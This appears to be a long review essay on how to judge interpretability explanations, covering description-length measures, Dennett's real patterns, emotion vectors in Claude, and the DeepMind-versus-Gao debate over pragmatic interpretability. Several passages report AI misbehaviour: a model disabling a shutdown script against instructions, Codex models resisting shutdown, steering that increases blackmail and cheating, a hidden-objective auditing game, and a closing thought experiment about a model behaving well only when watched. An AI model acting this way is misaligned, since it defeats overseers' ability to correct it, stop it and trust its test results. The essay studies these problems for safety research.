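- David Deutsch's account, which builds on Karl Popper's, requires explanations to be testable and hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit contrary evidence.
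- The nomological account favours explanations that appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of these virtues a mathematical definition. The one most relevant to a vocabulary is co-explanation, the benefit of explaining observations together:

co-explanation = log₂ P(all observations) − Σᵢ log₂ P(observation i)

Suppose a model refuses two requests, each with a 50% chance of refusal. If a separate concept governs each refusal, the chance of refusing both is 25%, and describing the refusals takes 2 bits. If a single concept governs both, so that the model refuses either both or neither, that chance is 50% and the description takes 1 bit. The single concept has a co-explanation of 1 bit.

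An explanation E can be defined as hard to vary if no small edit to it increases log P(data given E) − complexity(E). This quantity is the negative of the two-part code length, so no small edit to a hard-to-vary explanation shortens the code. A very different explanation could still give a shorter code, so a hard-to-vary explanation isn't necessarily the best one.

Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. The first two can rank sparse autoencoders differently. Suppose a dictionary of 1,024 learned features describes an activation with 10 of them, and a dictionary of about a million describes it with only 7. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer features are active. But identifying each active feature takes 10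 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the description is 100 bits long with the small dictionary and 140 with the large one.

Ayonrinde had earlier helped develop a sparse autoencoder that uses description length in place of sparsity. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this change prevents unwanted feature splitting, gives a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and makes the set of features unique. They acknowledge that ensuring the features matter for what the model does remains an open problem.

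Their assessment of four methods comes out roughly as follows:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering similar inputs or activations | Testable, and as simple as the researcher chooses | No causal mechanism, and possibly poor results on unusual inputs |
| Sparse autoencoders | One dictionary has to cover every activation at a layer | Easy to vary, since researchers can enlarge the dictionary, and some features hardly affect the output |
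| Circuits | Interventions test the causal claims | Separate explanations for related tasks, and few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy and simplicity both count directly | Nobody knows how to apply them usefully to much larger models |

Compact proofs, which some researchers consider promising, turn an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee about how often the model is right. Running the model on every input always gives such a guarantee, but a network that adds two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 runs. If the network adds column by column, a proof could check the columns separately, with 100 cases for the units and 200 for the tens (100 with a carry and 100 without). A false explanation would give a weak guarantee or none, because the network would not behave as the proof requires.

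Ayonrinde and Jaburi's assessment reflects their own judgement, and each of them has worked on one of the methods they favour. It rates what a method takes into account rather than the quality of particular explanations. It does identify a real gap, since researchers seldom try to explain many behaviours with the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare counting and classifying a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They mention a counterexample, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which models reuse for many tasks.

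### Compositional description length

A vocabulary for a model's internals should also make clear how the parts fit together. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the two-part code by treating the model's computation as the data and the explanation as the vocabulary. The first part of the code measures the explanation's complexity. The second measures how much one would have to add to correct the explanation, which they treat as a measure of faithfulness.

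In ordinary science, researchers minimise the sum of an explanation's complexity and its error because they can't tell which details of the data are noise. A neural network's computation is fully known, so Gauderis and colleagues instead set a limit on the error and look for the least complex explanation within it. The limit applies to each part as well as to the whole, so the description of a part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what it does. "This part is a mathematical function" is true but would fail because it lacks that detail. Researchers can also measure the error on the inputs that matter most to them, which would help them study rare behaviour such as sabotage.

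They estimate an explanation's complexity by its compositional description length, which has three components:

length = wiring between the parts + contents of the parts + translation into human concepts

A small classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour illustrates the first two. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection counts as 16.

| Description of the classifier | Wiring | Contents | Total |
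|---|---|---|---|
| One large part | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with a shared intermediate step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, but without the link from the shared step to the colour part | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Dividing the classifier into parts adds complexity to the wiring but removes more from the contents of the parts. Removing the link from the animal part to the colour part simplifies both the wiring and the contents, and it leaves the classifier's behaviour unchanged because the colour part did not need the information. The explanation also improves, since a reader can now understand the colour part without first understanding the animal part.

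The third component, translation, is the hardest. If a new division saves 80 bits on wiring and contents but its parts take 100 more bits to describe in human terms, the explanation gets 20 bits longer. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret. But nobody can write such a code without already knowing which structures those are. The paper suggests sparse or hierarchical ones, which is plausible, but it doesn't test this on human readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly point out in their earlier paper that a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

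### Choosing a level of description

A system can also be described at different levels. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how the hardware carries out those steps, which for a neural network means multiplying matrices. The school-method adder and the lookup table are the same at the computational level, since both add numbers, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Faithfulness to the steps is a standard for the algorithmic level. A short vocabulary at the computational level can cover a great deal without describing any mechanism.

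The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that higher-level concepts can be real, rather than only useful fictions, if they pick out a pattern. The paper's first example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones in every row, forming bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the picture can be described by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Listing nine exceptions would take about 90 bits, since identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

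The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule, shows how much calculation higher-level concepts can avoid. Small groups of cells called gliders seem to travel across the grid, although each cell stays where it is. People can build a general-purpose computer from such groups, so a large enough grid could play chess. Someone who recognised the grid as a chess player could predict its moves by looking for good ones, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells. Such predictions can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells break the machine.

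Dennett thinks there is no single right way to make this trade-off between brevity and error. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both make money, and Jones may even make more because the simple pattern leaves time for more bets. Dennett applies this to beliefs and desires too. Two accounts of a person's mind could predict equally well over the long run and still disagree about particular actions, with no deeper fact to show which is correct, so the choice between them would be practical.

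Two vocabularies could summarise a model's behaviour equally well on average but lead to different predictions about whether it would sabotage a project. Dennett accepts that such differences may be momentous. This is a problem for AI safety, because anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would care far more about the sabotage prediction than about how well each vocabulary summarises the model's behaviour on average.

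In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the linguists Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use Dennett's idea to defend grammatical concepts as explanations of language models. They argue that a grammatical structure can be real and explanatory even if it doesn't correspond to any single mechanism in the network. Beliefs work in the same way. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it. Their brains probably contain no separate item for that belief, but attributing it to them still predicts what they will say.

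Nefdt and Ladyman object that Futrell and Mahowald's comparison with the Game of Life gets the relationship backwards. In the game, complicated patterns arise from a simple rule, whereas in language a tidy theory describes a messy system. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are the better comparison, since what underlies them is also messy. Millière expects interpretability research to reveal which algorithms models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald support that research but doubt that the answers will be so clean. If they are right, failing to find a circuit for a grammatical concept doesn't show that the concept is useless, and the concept's success in describing behaviour isn't evidence that such a circuit exists.

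### Beliefs, goals and emotions in language models

People usually explain one another in psychological terms, which cover a lot of behaviour in a few words. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that AI researchers need this kind of explanation too. Researchers who know only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model can't tell whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, because it might believe it, have it as a goal or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, a model that believes a certain group is often denied loans is very different from one that aims to bring this about.

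Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's most relevant propositional attitudes (states such as belief and desire) over time. As a view about how to organise behaviour, the proposal implies that a list of active features is the wrong kind of vocabulary. Such a list leaves out the relations between concepts and the role a thought plays, both of which strongly affect what the system does next.

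*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of psychological concepts so far. The Anthropic team chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed directions that vary in emotionally neutral text.

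The resulting vectors respond to more than individual words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol and wants more. When the researchers changed one digit to make the dose a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers.

The vectors also affect what Claude does. The team asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead over another would be chosen about 77% of the time. In other tests, increasing the activation of the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail or to cheat on tasks, and increasing "calm" made it less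 likely.

Some evidence suggests that emotion words also organise the model's internal states compactly. Two axes accounted for 41% of the variation among the 171 emotion vectors. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people, the first axis closely matched human ratings of how pleasant an emotion is (correlation 0.81), and the second matched ratings of its intensity (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising because they expect a simple model of word meanings to show a similar structure. The 41% also measures only variation among the vectors, not how much of Claude's behaviour the two axes explain. To show that emotions organise the behaviour well, researchers would have to compare them with another vocabulary of the same size.

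The persona, the character a model plays, is a broader concept. Language models first learn to predict text by people and about fictional characters, and developers then train them to play an assistant. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this later training strengthened vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and weakened ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally difficult ones. One short description of how the character changed therefore covers both kinds of prompt, as a well-chosen concept should allow.

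### What human words bring with them

The usual objection to psychological words is that they import assumptions from the human case. A writer can use "desperate" without defining it because readers already know a great deal about desperation, but readers will also apply the parts of that knowledge that are false of the model. In terms of the two-part code, the word seems to add little length because readers' background knowledge supplies the definition, but each false expectation adds an exception that someone has to state.

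Sofroniew and colleagues found several such exceptions. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, so activity in the "afraid" vector doesn't by itself mean that the assistant is afraid. Language models also lack the bodily responses that accompany human emotions, such as a racing heart or the release of stress hormones.

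The team also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to recognise a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form the probe could not detect.

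The team therefore uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that are modelled on those of people with an emotion and produced by the model's representations of that emotion. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Readers can still use it to make useful predictions, such as that a "desperate" model is more likely to cheat, but it signals that other implications of emotion words may not hold.

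Chalmers's more general reply is that researchers can use words with fewer connotations, such as "model of the world" for belief and "goal" for desire, and refine them as they learn more. He calls the states these words describe generalized propositional attitudes and would attribute them even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. This avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories, and Chalmers accepts that AI may require new ones.

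A more neutral word also conveys less, though. When someone learns that a person has a goal, they expect that person to look for another route if the first is blocked. The generalized definition of "goal" doesn't support that expectation, because it also covers thermostats, which won't look for another route. Researchers who find a goal in a language model would have to establish separately whether the model plans, persists and hides what it is doing. Adding those facts makes the definition longer but more informative. Researchers can reasonably start with human words as long as they treat the implications as hypotheses, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the persistence of emotions.

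### Is a shorter explanation more likely to be true?

A short description is evidence of a real pattern, because there are few short descriptions and so few random records can have one. If someone fixes the coding language in advance, fewer than one in 500,000 random records can be shortened by 20 bits or more. So if a few concepts shorten the record of a model's behaviour by thousands of bits, the pattern they describe is almost certainly not a coincidence.

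But length depends on the language, as Goodman's argument about "grue" suggests. For any two programming languages, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount can be hundreds or thousands of bits, so switching languages could erase a saving of 80 bits, as in the last step of the animal classifier, but not a saving that keeps growing as the record gets longer.

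A pattern that is certainly real may still reveal little about its cause. Dennett produced one set of bars by printing sharp edges and adding noise. He produced another by scattering dots more densely around five positions, then using a simple procedure to sharpen the contrast until edges appeared. "Five black bars" is a good short description of both sets but doesn't distinguish the two processes. Dennett notes that the edges could, because the second process more often puts them a dot or so out of place. Dismissing those displaced edges as noise would discard the evidence about the mechanism.

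Which claims a short description supports therefore depends on the data it has to cover. If the data are a model's outputs, brevity supports claims about what the model does. "It adds the two numbers" is the shortest good description of the lookup table's outputs, and it is true at that level. If the data also include activations and the results of interventions, brevity supports claims about the mechanism, because a false account would need many corrections to fit the data. "It adds the columns and carries" stays short for the adder, but it needs so many corrections for the lookup table that it is no longer short.

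Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test than Dennett's and applies it to the interpretation itself. A system properly instantiates a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This test would count against the flexible alignment maps that matched untrained networks, if those maps need long programs. It would not rule out every misleading map. A map that itself adds X and Y for the lookup table is very short, so researchers would still have to test the table to show that it never adds them.

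Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a reason to expect simple mechanisms. A model can handle new inputs well only by exploiting regularities in its training data, and regularities make a description compressible. A model that generalises should therefore contain some structure that a short explanation can capture. They acknowledge that models also memorise some answers and rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. In those cases the true explanation is long, and a researcher who preferred a shorter one would choose the wrong explanation.

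## Whether usefulness should replace faithfulness as the standard

Faithfulness and usefulness don't always go together, and Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind now puts usefulness first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team said it had switched from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, now called ambitious interpretability, to pragmatic interpretability, which judges research by its results on measurable tasks. It wants more researchers to do the same.

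A pragmatic project starts from a goal that would directly help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The team calls this goal the North Star. One example is being able to tell when a future model is lying. The team can't measure progress on that directly because the future model doesn't exist yet, so it picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers more confident that they had moved towards the North Star. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

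The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it accepts that people with other aims may not share its urgency. But it thinks that even someone who only wants to understand networks should test each insight on an objective task. This claim is about how to recognise a good explanation, so it concerns the whole field.

### Scores that are hard to interpret

The argument starts from the observation that researchers easily fool themselves, and the team's main evidence is its own work. For much of 2024, it tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. It succeeded but couldn't say how useful the improvement was. Zero reconstruction error would be wonderful but is probably unattainable, and nobody knows what a smaller error above zero makes possible. The team learned more when it predicted that classifiers built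 from learned features would perform better on unfamiliar data and found that they mostly didn't.

Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious work also has good measures of progress. Gao would test a feature's description by replacing the feature's real activity with simulated activity and checking that the model still performs well. For circuits, Gao favours causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not hurt the model's performance. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but Gao sees this as plenty of room for measurable improvement.

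Circuit explanations have already improved somewhat. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole range of training text instead of averages over the task's own prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team trained new models designed to be interpretable, while the older circuit came from an ordinary GPT-2.

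Gao's tests are better than reconstruction error because they check whether the model still works when the explanation replaces the computation it describes. They don't fully answer the complaint, because a circuit with a high score may still have no clear use. Google DeepMind would also judge ambitious research by its results on tasks, and says it would welcome a highly complicated method that demonstrably worked.

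### How much understanding is enough

The DeepMind team also argues that partial understanding has been enough for useful results. Its main example is the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers affected the model's awareness of tests while knowing little about how that awareness worked.

Another example comes from its own study of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers never looked at the model's activations, but they read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute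 priority, the model always complied.

The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which it is willing to leave unexplained. It thinks a complete account is far out of reach, partly because components can take over from one another, which makes evidence from interventions unreliable, and because today's models reason at length and use tools many times.

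Gao compares fixes without understanding to repairing a program by switching settings on and off until it works again, which leaves nobody knowing when it will break. Someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know whether it will work on the next model, or at least to get a warning before it fails. The shutdown study illustrates the problem. According to a footnote in the DeepMind post, the safety organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt. The DeepMind team guesses that models trained heavily on code treat a shutdown script as a puzzle, but it can't check because it has no access to their internals. The explanation for Gemini may still be right, but it left unclear which other models it would cover.

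Gao's other analogy is to debugging. A programmer can print a few values while a program runs and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao expects seeing the whole state to matter most when it is hard to tell from behaviour which explanation is right, such as when a model may be scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate).

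One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is a coherent goal, because a large model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold. A person could perhaps look up the relevant part for each question, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to check the rest of the model for hidden structure that overturns it. If ambitious researchers settle for good arguments that fall short of certainty, the commenter sees little reason to distinguish their work from pragmatic work. Another commenter thinks a difference remains. If developers keep correcting a model according to some warning signal, they may train it to hide the signal. An account of the mechanism might withstand that pressure better, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

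### What success on a proxy task shows

Google DeepMind argues that a task can test understanding, in response to the common objection that tasks measure only performance. Any explanation that implies a testable prediction provides such a task, for example predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively.

The team's best example is the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams who didn't know the goal to find it. Three succeeded. Unlike a real audit, the game has a known answer, so the organisers could check what the teams found.

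Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the auditing game, for example, DeepMind concedes in a footnote to its post that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the auditors had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. A real scheming model might come with no such documents.

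Suppose a new auditing method either reads goals from activations or only finds suspicious text, and we think the two are equally likely. If a method that reads goals would win the game 90% of the time and one that only finds text would win 80% of the time, a win raises the probability that the method reads goals from 50% to just 53%. If the organisers remove the documents and the chances of winning become 85% and 5%, a win raises that probability to 94%. The second game is a far better test of whether a method reads goals, though the method may well score lower on it.

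The DeepMind team can accept all of this. Its own criterion, that success should change the researchers' minds about progress on the North Star, excludes a game that can be won with a text search. Joshi and colleagues are right that the pragmatic approach needs the identifiability it tries to avoid, but it needs only a weak kind. Users of a lie detector don't need to know which of two mechanisms is operating if both would make it work on future models, but they do need to rule out mechanisms that would make it fail. The two groups still disagree about how to rule these out. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result will carry over and then check them. The DeepMind team relies more on trying the method in new conditions and looking for ways it could break.

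### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and in 90 of them the model's reasoning includes something like "I should lie now". A detector that looks for such phrases scores 90%. If a future model writes them in only two lies out of 100, the same detector scores 2%. Researchers who improved the detector's handling of these phrases would raise the benchmark score without getting closer to detecting lies in that model.

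The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace it when it does. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the pragmatic approach, still describes this divergence as the framework's main risk, because the harder people optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal.

One defence is for researchers to optimise a different quantity from the one they want to learn about. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, they could safely choose a steering vector by how well it reduced the model's awareness of being tested. Choosing it by how much misbehaviour it produced would have ruined the measurement, because a vector that simply caused misbehaviour would have been chosen.

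People can optimise for faithfulness scores as easily as for measures of usefulness, so Goodhart's law applies to both. Researchers who train an alignment map to maximise its accuracy, for example, may end up with a map that fits even untrained networks. The law is therefore a reason to use several measures, but not a reason to prefer either standard.

### Galileo's telescope

David Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind post with a story about glass. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were putting their skill to practical use by making spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the telescope, and a year later Galileo improved the design and showed it to the Venetian Senate, which valued it for spotting ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, with no such practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers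 a similar opportunity, because for the first time people can take apart a thinking thing other than a brain and ask what belief or meaning consists of.

In a related comment on the DeepMind post, one reader imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. If the effects of the most important discoveries are this hard to predict, requiring every project to have a plan for its effects would exclude those discoveries.

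The DeepMind team says this might be true, and it wants part of the field to do curiosity-driven work. It argues only that such work already attracts more researchers than its results justify, so the next researcher should probably choose something pragmatic. Within projects, the team recommends that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

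Bau's example of Galileo supports less than it seems to. A reader pointed out that Galileo had a purpose, since astronomers were arguing about whether the Earth moves, and Bau agreed and revised the text. We also remember Galileo because he found something, and we rarely hear about people who pointed instruments at things and saw nothing. Galileo could also have met the two-week limit, since he first noticed the moons on 7 January 1610 and worked out within about a week that they circle Jupiter. But the limit would hinder slow theoretical work such as Darwin's, who spent two decades on natural selection before publishing. The DeepMind team does accept longer periods where results take longer to arrive.

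### Does usefulness crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, predicts that the pragmatic approach will fail by its own standards. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both understanding a model and improving some chosen metric. But an improved metric is easy to see and understanding is not, so the metric will come to determine which projects continue. Interpretability methods are also slow and expensive, and they now have to beat prompting. The essay predicts that the surviving work will be whatever beats prompting, whether or not it taught anyone anything, and it advises researchers to commit to one of the two goals.

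Some of the DeepMind team's statements support the prediction. The team says the Sonnet 4.5 experiment worked with a model's internals but wasn't interpretability, because its main purpose was control. The team's work also now includes methods that don't use the internals at all.

But the metric can also measure understanding, if researchers derive it from an explanation. In a project that the team supervised, two researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. They found that the models differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and backtracks. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part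 of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody needs the hybrid as a product, so its score was useful only as a test of the explanation.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep both faithfulness and usefulness as standards. They call research actionable if it changes people's decisions about something other than interpretability. Research is more actionable if it specifies the action more precisely and if someone has better tested that the action helps. For example, a method for editing facts that comes with instructions and test results is much stronger in both respects than a claim that "this could inform safety research."

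The criteria for usefulness depend on who will act on the explanation. A developer who wants to change a model needs a method that works better than prompting and fine-tuning, applies to other models and doesn't affect unrelated behaviour. A doctor who uses a model needs explanations that are understandable and stable and that improve the doctor's decisions. A regulator needs a form of oversight that is less burdensome than a blunt measure such as halting deployment.

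Faithfulness appears on the developer's list. Orgad and colleagues say, for example, that someone who claims to have found the step at which a model compares two items while sorting a list should be able to intervene there and swap those two items in the output. They treat understandability as a separate matter, since an accurate explanation can still be useless to the doctor. They therefore see faithfulness as something useful research often needs, and don't propose replacing it with usefulness. They also accept that exploratory research may not be actionable for years.

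### What is there and what works

Philosophers drew similar distinctions long before interpretability research began. Joshi and colleagues say an explanation has ontological faithfulness if it describes what is really there, and instrumental adequacy if it serves a purpose such as prediction or control, whether or not it describes what is really there. When a researcher reports a "deception feature", the first standard requires that the model represents deception and uses that representation. The second requires only that acting on the feature reliably has the intended effects. Joshi and colleagues think researchers often claim the first and demonstrate the second. They cite a 2021 finding by Yanai Elazar and colleagues that how easily a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how much the model's performance on its task depends on that property.

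The view that explanations should be judged by their usefulness has respectable defenders. For pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey, two theories don't really disagree if it makes no practical difference which one is true. Bas van Fraassen held that scientists can accept a theory because it is right about everything observable, without believing its claims about the unobservable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatist position, treating an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network that should answer a chosen range of questions correctly. It still sets strict requirements, including comparisons with random networks, so being a pragmatist doesn't mean accepting weak evidence.

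Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable applies differently to a neural network than to an atom. Researchers can read every activation, so little inside the network is unobservable in principle, but they can't observe how the model will act on inputs nobody has tried. For AI safety, the important gap is between tested and untested behaviour.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim were among the first to ask researchers to judge interpretability by tasks. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they worried that the field relied on researchers' sense of what looked interpretable, and they described three kinds of evaluation. In the most demanding kind, real users do their work with the explanations. In a less demanding kind, people do a simplified task. The least demanding kind involves no people and uses a formal proxy, such as the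 size of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended this last kind mainly where experiments with people had already supported the proxy. Reconstruction error never had that support, and the DeepMind team made a similar complaint eight years later.

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) discuss medical AI and treat explainability as relative to a context, an audience and a purpose. Roughly, a system is explainable to someone if another person can give them the information they need to draw the conclusions their purpose requires. A patient deciding on an operation and an engineer looking for a fault may therefore need different explanations of the same prediction, and we can't judge how good an explanation is without knowing whom it is for. Truth still matters for both, because a false explanation can lead either of them to a wrong conclusion.

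### Can a false simplification give understanding?

If understanding requires truth, a useful fiction about a model gives control at best. But science is full of useful fictions. To explain why halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, physicists pretend that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that idealisations are everywhere in science and that scientists mostly have no plan to remove them. Idealisations help people see a causal pattern that the full detail would hide, and Potochnik holds that science aims at understanding, not truth as such.

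Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), applies a similar idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin to opaque AI models. Elgin holds that someone can understand part of the world through a model that is literally false. Páez notes that this is easier to defend for understanding a subject as a whole than for understanding why something happened. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds a third kind, functional understanding, which is knowing what something is supposed to do without knowing how it does it. The explanation "It adds the two numbers" gives functional understanding of the lookup table for sums.

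In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) apply the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful to simplified models of AI systems. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit, which a trained person can use to work out what the system would do in other cases and where it might break. But they doubt that giving someone a simplified model is a good way to explain a particular decision to them.

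The two-step account of the Dallas prompt shows when a false simplification helps. It leaves out the shortcut that Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses. If the shortcut contributed 5% of the model's preference for "Austin", the omission would be harmless because the shortcut would make little difference to the answer. A reader could still learn the main reason for it from the simple account and predict what happens when someone replaces "Texas" with "California". If the shortcut contributed 80%, the reader would learn the wrong reason.

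Researchers can't know that an omission is harmless unless they know roughly what has been left out. Physicists know that real molecules have a size, and that this starts to matter at high pressure, so they can say where the ideal gas law fails. Interpretability researchers usually can't say where their explanation of a large model fails. They may have left out messy heuristics that were too hard to study, without knowing whether those heuristics matter. A deliberately false simplification can give understanding, but only with some evidence about where it stops working. An explanation that is incomplete in ways nobody has measured deserves less trust.

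### Two explanations of a well-behaved model

A thought experiment challenges all these positions. Suppose a model has behaved well in every test, and researchers have two explanations. Explanation A is that the model has adopted its developers' aims. Explanation B is that it has other aims and behaves well whenever it judges that someone may be watching. Both have predicted its behaviour equally well so far, and both correctly predict the effect of each steering vector in use.

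| Situation | Prediction of A | Prediction of B |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary test | Behaves well | Behaves well |
| A test while researchers add a refusal direction | Refuses more | Refuses more |
| A test that the model mistakes for real use | Behaves well | May misbehave |
| A test while researchers suppress the model's belief that it is being watched | Behaves well | May misbehave |
| Real use that the model thinks nobody is watching | Behaves well | May misbehave |

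A careful pragmatist would not call A and B equally good, as someone who equated usefulness with test scores would have to. The explanations differ about what will happen after deployment, which is what the research is meant to find out, so even James would say that they really disagree. Google DeepMind names stopping models from acting differently when tested as one of its North Stars. A pragmatist would therefore conclude from the tie that nobody has yet found the right proxy task.

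More tests of the old kind won't help us decide between explanations A and B. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that B is right. If the model recognises every test, both explanations predict perfect behaviour, so the probability is still 10% after 1,000 clean results, meaning tests without misbehaviour. Now suppose one test in 100 deceives the model, and that under B it would misbehave in a tenth of those. Each clean result then has a probability of 99.9% under B. The probability of 1,000 clean results is about 37% under B and 100% under A, so our probability for B falls to about 4%. This calculation illustrates the objection that Joshi and colleagues make, and shows that a pragmatist can answer it with better tests. However, it depends on knowing how often the tests deceive the model, and a more capable model may recognise more of them.

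The evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim considered best, real work in real conditions, isn't available before deployment. Developers could secretly record what the model does in real use, but by then any harm may already have happened. For Nyrup and Robinson, the choice between explanation A, "the model behaves well", and explanation B, "the model behaves well when watched", depends on who is asking. An engineer who uses the model only under visible supervision can work with either. For an official who has to approve it for unsupervised use, A would be a dangerous idealisation if B is true, because it leaves out the condition the official needs to know about.

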